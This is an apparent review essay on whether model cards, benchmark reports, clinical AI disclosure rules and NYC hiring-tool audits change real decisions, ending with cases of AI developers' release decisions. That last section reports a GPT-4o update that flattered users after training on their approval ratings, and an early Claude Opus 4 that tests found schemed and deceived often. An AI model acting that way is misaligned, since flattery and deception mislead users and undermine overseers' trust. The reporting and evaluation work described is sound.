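A manager who asks "Do you see any ethical problems here?" might achieve as much as a document several pages long, with less work. By the end of the interviews, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named an ethical problem, and five of them needed only a direct question. However, the question can't supply facts, such as where the photos came from.

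Four engineers, all of whom had the datasheet, considered looking for a different dataset. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a changed decision. Boyd suggests that the extra detail made them confident enough to judge the data unsuitable. But the engineers were only describing plans for an imaginary client, and one engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

Noticing a problem also didn't guarantee a good solution. Two engineers, one from each group, considered making light-skinned faces darker to balance the data. The one with the datasheet then realised that facial features differ as well as skin colour, and decided it was probably a bad idea.

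### Wording, charts and warnings

The same facts may lead to different choices depending on how a card presents them. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments in which people chose between two automated investment models. One model gave men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women.

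In the first experiment, 1,326 people each made 48 such choices. Those who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that numbers in text make the gap between men and women easier to calculate, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

The second experiment, with 410 people, tested eight wordings and four chart designs. This time people chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%), a difference that is probably too small to matter. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the second used far fewer combinations of returns. If they're right, the advantage of text depends on the particular numbers, so a card's designer can't count on it.

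In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender." The warning had a large effect, even when it was false:

| Bar chart | Share of choices for the fair model |
|---|---|
| No warning | 38.0% |
| Warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| False warning on the fair model | 25.4% |

The false warning contradicted the chart directly below it, which showed equal returns for men and women. So a short verdict on a card may influence readers more than the data does, which is dangerous if the verdict is wrong. Developers usually write their own cards, so they are more likely to leave out a deserved warning than to add a false one.

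Readers' own interests also affected their choices. In the first experiment, when people invested for themselves and the biased model favoured their gender, only 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model. When the biased model favoured the other gender, 50% of men and 69% of women did. Neither choice was objectively correct, since a person may reasonably care more about returns than about fairness. The participants also had no money at stake, and people choosing a model for an employer might weigh returns and fairness differently.

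Researchers who compare designs also need to decide what counts as success. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust in displays of biased models. Someone who understands that a model is biased has a reason to trust it less, so a company that chose the card design with the highest trust ratings might reject the one that readers understood best.

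## Interviews and surveys about benchmarks and evaluation reports

Download counts show which models people choose but not why, so researchers have asked people who build, buy or oversee AI systems how they use benchmark scores, model cards and other reports. Many say they use public scores to narrow their options, then rely on their own tests or colleagues' advice. Most of these studies are small, and people's accounts of what they do aren't always accurate.

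### Low scores and high scores

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy.

For researchers, a better score was often enough. One team leader said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which a ranking doesn't show. An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those scores might be too low to rely on, or very good if people score only 60%.

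Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a model's deployment, but a high score doesn't guarantee it. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist at a company described colleagues who saw a score fall, discovered they had made a mistake, and worked late to get a better version ready before release.

The interviews contain less evidence about launch decisions. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, which supports the claim about high scores but contradicts the one about low scores. The company scientist said he got nervous when people argued that a benchmark result made a model ready to launch, so some people apparently treat a high score as enough.

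The pattern would make sense if companies use benchmarks as a cheap first test and run more expensive tests only on the models that pass. A high score would then affect the outcome, because without it the company might not have run the later tests. Someone who remembers only the final test before launch could underrate the benchmark's influence.

Many of the product and policy staff were building their own tests. One company had its own safety policy, which no public benchmark covered. Another kept its test data secret so that AI developers couldn't train models on it. A third relied on people to judge its models' output, because the differences that mattered were too subtle for an automatic score. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, notes that they have to assess qualities that are specific to their product and often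 hard to define.

### Choosing by score or by advice

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. Even technical staff were unfamiliar with well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and struggled to connect a score with their own project. Yet they said that raw scores would make them more likely to pick the top-scoring model, even if another did equally well in practice and fitted the city's values better.

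The city responded with a website that compares more than 30 models. It replaces raw scores for quality with ratings from 1 to 5, and also shows bias, energy use and cost. An advisory board of nine city employees helped choose these criteria and rated inclusion and factuality highest. The team also surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, who cared most about quality and factuality, and much less about inclusion and sustainability. Samson and colleagues suggest that these users may not know about the wider risks, but the users may just have different priorities.

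Simple ratings are easier to read, but they give more influence to whoever sets them. Readers may trust a wrong rating over the data, as they did with the false warnings in Gaba and colleagues' experiment.

Some people rarely look at published scores. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through a Canadian university and personal contacts. Seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues or other people they trusted. One picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. The people who made the recommendations may have used leaderboards (public rankings of models), so scores could still have had an indirect influence.

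Sadeghi and colleagues describe a "near-universal" paradox in which researchers distrust leaderboards but still use them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards. The interviewer showed participants examples, so some may have formed their opinions during the interview.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish or use models on Hugging Face. When documentation was incomplete, users tested the model themselves, looked for information elsewhere or gave up on the model. Only 8.6% said that selecting a model was hard, while 40% said it was easy and the rest were neutral. Missing documentation may therefore matter less to people who can easily test a model themselves. But these ratings don't show whether people chose well, because someone who unknowingly chose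 a poor model might also have found the choice easy.

### What policy staff want from test results

For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people (ten, according to the abstract) about what they need from evaluation results. Five work in policy, four of them in government. Of the four in government, two test models at a North American agency without regulatory powers, one leads an evaluation team at a European agency, and one is a policy assistant in the European Union. Judging by these descriptions, none of the four decides whether a company may release a model.

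Interviewees repeatedly raised four questions about a published score:

- Could someone else run the same test again?
- Does the documentation explain enough to interpret the score?
- Did the model's developer or an independent group report it?
- Can readers fairly compare it with scores from other sources?

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the scores they examined lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several parties had, their scores could differ widely. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

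The team built a website that presents this information in two ways. The research view lists details such as missing settings and differences between test procedures. The summary view is for policymakers, who have little time to piece together technical details, according to the policy interviewees. It explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use. If nobody has published how the testers prompted the model, the summary states this.

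This website gives no grades, unlike Amsterdam's, so readers still have to decide whether a score is good enough for their purpose. The product and policy staff in Hardy and colleagues' study found this the hardest part.

Nobody has tested whether the website changes decisions. One policy interviewee said the time it saves is "huge", and another preferred it to other ways of reviewing results. But Reuel and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own networks and asked for opinions of their own tool, which tends to produce favourable answers. They plan more systematic usability tests. They also asked what decisions interviewees were trying to make when they looked at results, but the paper mostly reports what information people wanted. Accounts of actual decisions would have been more useful for judging whether that information could change people's decisions.

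### What non-experts learn from a model card

Many people who use AI models have no training in machine learning. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) gave 20 analysts without such training a standard Hugging Face card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure. The example was unusually confusing because the model was adapted from another and the relevant information was spread over two cards.

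The analysts then tried an interactive card, which had a plain-language summary and charts of the model's performance for different groups. They could also enter their own sentences and see how the model classified them. Eighteen found this card easier to understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But everyone had seen the standard card first, and the researchers demonstrated the interactive one before the analysts explored it. Some of its apparent advantage may have come from what the analysts already knew about the model.

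In Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), by contrast, most of the eight respondents were overwhelmed by an interactive card from Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors. Several suggested offering it to advanced users in addition to a basic card. With so few respondents, the disagreement could simply reflect who took part.

One analyst interviewed by Crisan and colleagues imagined having six or seven model cards open at work to rule out unsuitable models, much as Hardy and colleagues' interviewees used low benchmark scores. Another said they would lose patience after searching for information for 30 to 40 seconds. If these readers are typical, a card needs to state the model's purpose at the top. Respondents to Hugging Face's survey also most often said they needed to know a model's task. Yet Kadasi and colleagues inspected the cards of 500 sentiment models and found that 85% didn't describe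 the model's direct use.

The analysts got little from the material on ethics. Only four of the 20 said that the interactive card's examples of ethically difficult cases could prompt discussion. One thought unintended uses were important but didn't see how a reader could know what they were.

### A short card compared with a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave people a task rather than only asking for their opinions. An impact assessment describes the likely benefits and harms of an AI system. The researchers condensed this information into a card with short phrases and simple charts, and compared it with a longer report on the same topics.

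The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each person used the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the supermarket's car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document the writer had used, rated the emails from 1 to 5.

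| | Developers (65) | Compliance experts (65) | Public (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Average time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Average time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

People wrote better emails with the card and finished 17% to 25% faster. The difference in quality was large, at about one standard deviation, yet only a modest majority of the experts preferred the card. Some participants preferred the report because it gave them more material for their argument.

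However, the scoring may have favoured the card. An email earned a high rating if it made a clear recommendation and supported it with varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards. These topics closely match the card's sections, so someone who worked through the card from top to bottom would probably score well.

The ratings also measured how well people argued for a decision, not whether they made the right one. The systems were imaginary and neither recommendation was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the card improved decisions. A company might receive a well-argued email in favour of a system it should reject. Bogucka and colleagues think the card shouldn't replace a full report where a company needs detailed evidence that it complies with the law.

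### Stated use and observed behaviour

Interviewees can misreport their behaviour. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that people may exaggerate how carefully they read because they want to appear competent. Volunteers for a study of benchmarks are also likely to be more interested in them than most users are. The researchers deliberately included people who had decided against using benchmarks, but they were a small part of the sample.

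What people say and what they do seem to differ most on bias and limitations. Respondents to Hugging Face's survey ranked the section on these topics second among those they would read first. But their ranking closely followed the order of the sections in the survey, so it may show little about their interests. None of the user questions that Toma and colleagues classified were about ethical considerations or caveats, although people may read such sections without asking questions about them.

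Wu and colleagues sampled 18 popular model cards and found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Readers say they want this information, but the finding doesn't show that it attracted them.

Almost all the engineers in Boyd's study opened the datasheet, but they had it in front of them and had time to read it, whereas someone browsing Hugging Face has thousands of cards to choose from.

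Download records are more consistent with what people say about following others. Downloads of the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues studied were heavily concentrated on the most popular ones, as we would expect if users copied one another. Popularity was a poor guide to performance, which makes it less likely that the concentration arose because users independently found the best models.

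The claim that professionals run their own tests is harder to check, because companies rarely publish the results or the names of the models they rejected. Researchers could ask companies to record their preferred model before and after they read a benchmark score or card, and again after their own tests. This would show which source changed the choice, without relying on anyone's memory.

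## Disclosure laws: clinical AI documentation and hiring audits

Many people who choose AI systems say they want better documentation, and two American governments have made it compulsory. A federal rule, since repealed, required the makers of hospital software to describe their predictive tools to users. A New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of the software they use to screen job applicants, but few seem to have done so. People soon argued about whether anyone used the documents required by either measure, with very little data to settle the question.

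### Thirty-one facts about each clinical tool

American hospitals keep patient records in software from companies such as Epic and Oracle, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but according to the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified products. Many of these products include predictive tools, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

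From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool in their certified software, in effect a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the vendor would monitor it. A law firm's summary, Quarles' *HHS Finalizes AI Transparency Rule*, describes the rule's aim as helping clinical users judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

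Facts like these could change a purchase. California's letter cites a widely used program that selected patients for extra care. It used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A buyer who read that the program relied on costs could have spotted the problem, but only if they also knew why costs were misleading.

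### The proposal to drop the requirement

HHS proposed the repeal in December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The agency argued that clinicians weren't using the information, that the expected benefits hadn't appeared, that technology companies outside the certification scheme didn't face the same requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

HHS wrote that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to use the information. It said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of it. It also knew of no research showing that the requirement had helped healthcare organisations evaluate AI or use it well.

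California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied in February 2026. His office had begun an inquiry into healthcare algorithms in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and said vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking how this affected bias.

Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. According to the letter, the coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. Bonta argued that if some clinicians found the federal cards difficult, HHS should improve the cards and keep the requirement.

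This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information and some evidence that they wanted it, but it doesn't show that they used the cards. The inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, and the letter doesn't separate what hospitals said before that date from what they said after. The survey included technology companies and academics as well as hospitals, and respondents could call transparency important without having to act on it. The 36 health systems are stronger evidence because introducing a card takes some work, though a hospital could have a card on file and never consult it.

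Bonta's most specific point is that federal anti-discrimination rules require healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. A hospital can't easily do this if the vendor won't disclose the inputs. Unlike most model cards, the vendor's documentation here has a specific reader and a specific use, which is to help the hospital comply with the rules.

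### The final rule

HHS finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December as the effective date. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that vendors will no longer have to display the 31 facts or keep them up to date, and that a separate requirement to manage the risks of their predictive tools will also end. HHS's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the whole package as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation.

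According to Nonalgorithmic, HHS said it removed the cards because clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of the public comments had opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software. HHS acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement anyway. The investor newsletter article *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) adds that officials had seen no benefits that justified the cost.

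Buyers were among the opponents of the plan to remove the cards. The American Hospital Association (2026) has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other healthcare organisations, and TechTarget reports that it disagreed with the plan. This suggests that hospitals saw some value in the cards, but vendors produced them, so hospitals had little reason to give them up even if they seldom read them.

HHS expects to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. Deciding whether the cards were worth keeping would require knowing their separate cost.

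HHS treated privacy and security differently. It had proposed to remove all 13 of those criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Healthcare providers had warned that they would have to check for the security features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas the market can judge how a vendor explains its AI, which is a design choice. I don't find this convincing, because buyers can't easily verify a model's accuracy either.

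### A sepsis model that performed worse than stated

Epic's sepsis model shows how hard that can be. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although little independent evidence about its accuracy had been published. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

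Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients who developed sepsis above those who didn't, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

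Part of the gap may reflect differences between hospitals' patients, or between definitions of when sepsis begins. In either case, a hospital that turned on the alerts expecting the accuracy Epic had stated would still have gotten less accurate alerts than it expected.

The model was in use years before the 31 facts became compulsory, so we can only guess whether a card would have helped. The card would probably have contained Epic's own figures, and a buyer who believed them would have been more confident in a poor tool. However, the 31 facts included how the tool had been validated externally, and a careful buyer who found little under that heading might have tested the model on the hospital's own patients first. The card would then have helped by prompting that test.

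In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model after criticism of its false alarms. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that independent tests influenced the company. Fung and colleagues would count this as a disclosure that reached its last stage, where the organisation under scrutiny responds. But outside researchers made the disclosure, and a rule that relies on vendors to describe their own tools might not have produced it.

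### What the missing evidence shows

HHS was right that no public evidence showed people opening the cards. But that is only weak evidence that the cards went unopened, because use probably didn't leave a public trace. Healthcare Dive reported that the original rule gave access to "a limited set of identified users", so outsiders had no way to count readers. Any access records would belong to vendors and hospitals, which have little reason to publish them. HHS also made the claim less than a year after the requirement began, leaving researchers very little time to run and publish a study.

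The strength of HHS's argument depends on how hard anyone had looked for evidence that hospital staff use the cards. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that staff use them. If we think there was a 10% chance that public evidence of use would have appeared within the year, then seeing none lowers the chance that staff use the cards only to 47%. If we had expected evidence to appear 80% of the time, it would fall to 17%.

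HHS could reasonably reply that a costly requirement needs positive evidence of benefit, whatever the reason for the lack of it. The claim about clinicians is also plausible. In experiments, clinicians got little help even from explanations displayed right beside the AI's advice, and a doctor on a busy ward has less time to read than a study participant. But HHS created the requirement and ran the certification scheme, so it was better placed than anyone else to ask vendors for usage data. If a government can repeal a disclosure rule because nobody measured its use, it can make any such rule open to repeal by not collecting the data.

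Use by clinicians is also a poor guide to use by buyers. A hospital committee of five might read a card and reject a bad alert that would have covered 20,000 patients a year. Only five people would have read the card, but their decision would affect all 20,000 patients. HHS mentioned administrators in its proposal, but its main finding about use, as reported from the final rule, concerned what clinicians did during care.

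A little evidence suggests that buyers used the cards. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a handbook on governing clinical AI, tells hospitals to require the 31 facts before they accept a tool. It also reports that the federal rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards as a standard format. Staff may not follow these written policies, and large academic centres have far more expertise than a typical hospital. Still, the policies show how a card could affect a purchase even if no clinician opens it.

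### How HHS could have measured use

Access logs would have been the easiest evidence to collect, because software can record the date each time someone opens a card, along with that person's job. HHS's focus on clinicians would look mistaken if purchasing and safety teams were opening cards in the weeks before a tool went live. The case for repeal would be much stronger if almost nobody was opening them.

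Logs would miss people who read a copy in an email or in a committee's papers. They also can't show whether reading a card changed a decision, since a manager might open it only to complete a form.

HHS set the same deadline for all certified software, so there was no comparison group to show whether the cards changed decisions. It could have chosen at random which hospitals would get the cards in 2025 and which in 2026. Researchers could then have compared how many tools each group rejected, switched off or restricted to certain patients during 2025. They could also have tested how accurate the remaining tools were on each hospital's own patients, to see whether the new decisions were better.

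This design could miss one of the most useful effects of disclosure, which is that a vendor required to publish a tool's weaknesses may fix them for all its customers before publishing. Hospitals in both groups would then get the better tool, and the comparison would show no difference even though the requirement had worked. Giving vendors different starting dates would help detect this effect, but the result would be less precise because there are far fewer vendors than hospitals.

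In a pilot scheme run by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, AI systems assess requests for treatment and clinicians review the results. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. These figures measure the effect of reviewers rather than documents, but a hospital could keep a similarly simple record of how cards affect its purchases.

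Under the repeal, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract from 28 December, as Nonalgorithmic advises. The number that do will roughly show how much buyers value the information. It will probably be an underestimate, because a small rural hospital may want the facts but be unable to make a large vendor supply them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

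The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The law relies on applicants, campaigners and employers to respond to the results.

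In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools. The law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiters look at an algorithm's ranking can publish no audit on the grounds that its recruiters make the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or isn't covered by it.

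This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may be that fair, but employers with worse results had a strong incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them. An applicant who read only the published audits could easily form too favourable a view of hiring tools in general.

A later search for every audit published under the law found 116 by early November 2024. The researchers had great difficulty finding the audits and extracting their figures, and an ordinary job applicant is unlikely to try as hard.

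### Enforcement and the response of applicants

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks.

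RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases. One company could account for several of the 17, but the gap is still too large for the city's count to be a reliable measure of compliance. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

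According to the comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often didn't know that software was screening them, so they couldn't complain about it. A system that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers that disclose least.

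Neither the student investigation nor the comptroller's review measured whether any applicant or employer acted on an audit. The students looked for documents, and the comptroller examined the city's enforcement. So nobody knows whether a real applicant has withdrawn, asked for a different assessment or complained because of a published result.

Few applicants are likely to change their decisions because of a hiring audit. An audit gives average results for large groups and can't predict how the tool will treat one person. A woman who learns that a tool passes 40% of women and 50% of men may still have no better option than to apply. The audit helps her only if it leads her to seek another form of assessment or apply elsewhere. Audits may be more useful to lawyers or campaign groups looking for patterns across many employers.

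Employers have more choices, and they see the results first. A company that gets a poor audit could ask the vendor to fix the tool, or stop using it and publish nothing. The law would then have improved a decision, but Wright's students could not have distinguished that company from one that had ignored the law. Auditors are in the best position to tell the two apart, and could report how many audits they have carried out, how many were never published, and how many clients changed or dropped a tool after seeing the results.

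## Evaluation findings and release decisions at AI developers

AI developers that test their own models choose the tests, see the results first, decide on the release and write the public explanation. Employers in New York have similar control over their hiring audits, which they see before anyone else and can choose not to publish. A few developers' explanations are detailed enough to show what a test found and what the company did next. These suggest that findings affect releases, though an outsider usually can't tell what the company would have done otherwise.

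### Testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a new version of its model. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

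The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but released it because the trial users had responded well. This account is better causal evidence than most developers provide, since OpenAI names the decision, the evidence on each side and the evidence that settled it. However, OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing an update that users liked, so the trial may have influenced the decision less than the account suggests.

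The trial was also badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped make the model too agreeable. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would tend to score well.

That the testers seem right in hindsight doesn't mean OpenAI should always have acted on such vague complaints. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about the others. If they felt that most updates were slightly off, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

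Evidence from ordinary use had a much faster effect. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the model on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials looked good. The episode changed OpenAI's stated rules, but to show that the new rules changed a release, OpenAI would have to identify a launch that it blocked because of them.

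### Advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

Fortune (2025) reported in May that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for signs that the model might sabotage its users or developers, and Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived very often. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card for the version it released.

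The evidence that Apollo stopped a release is weak. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and Anthropic may never have planned to release the one that Apollo tested. Part of the problem may have been that this version obeyed its instructions too readily, which Anthropic's own staff could also have noticed. Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final version, so no comparable measurement shows how much of the deception remained.

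Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. These included measures against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Apollo had tested for different risks, so its warning probably doesn't explain these safeguards.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day allows a more informative comparison. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, and in the system card it attributed the choice to its testing. Both models had the same developer, release date and competitors, which makes it more likely that the difference in test results affected the decision. However, Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold that required the safeguards, and it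 called its decision precautionary and provisional.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and did not put it on general sale. The system card reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic says it restricted the release "based on these findings", because the same abilities could help attackers. Outside testers, including government organisations, had also examined the model.

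According to a footnote, the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company had concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by that policy remained low. Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's statement of its reasons and cannot check which result triggered the restriction, as they could have if the policy had required it.

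Restricting the release meant giving up sales, which makes the stated reason more believable. But a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises the model's power, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several hacking tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, checked Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that had made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker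 than the one the partners received.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Across 21 organisations, serious flaws recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, software that people had already checked heavily and scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

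Epoch's review makes Anthropic's explanation more credible, because a model with ordinary hacking abilities would have made the restriction look like marketing. But the review can't show that the findings caused the decision. Anthropic might have had other reasons to start with a few partners, and nobody outside the company knows what it would have done with a weaker model.

Another decision about Mythos Preview is easier to trace. Signs of strong abilities during training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done this before, so the early findings very probably changed its procedure. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have withheld the model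 from them after a bad result.

### A change to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training

A finding can also lead a developer to change a model before releasing it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

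Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained. Moonshot competes on benchmark scores, so its willingness to lose these points suggests that concern about misuse affected the training. It also had a reason to act at this stage, because it planned to let anyone download the model's weights, and a developer can't withdraw a model or add a filter once other people have copies.

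It is less clear that a particular test result prompted the change. The two scores measure the removal's effect, but Moonshot could have decided on it in advance as a general precaution, or to reassure customers and governments. The company still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the concern affected how it built the model more than whether it released it.

### Gaps in the public record

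Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Anthropic's earlier cards therefore covered only evaluations that ended in a release. If bad results had led Anthropic to abandon a model, the public would probably never have seen them, so the published cards make evaluations look less influential than they are.

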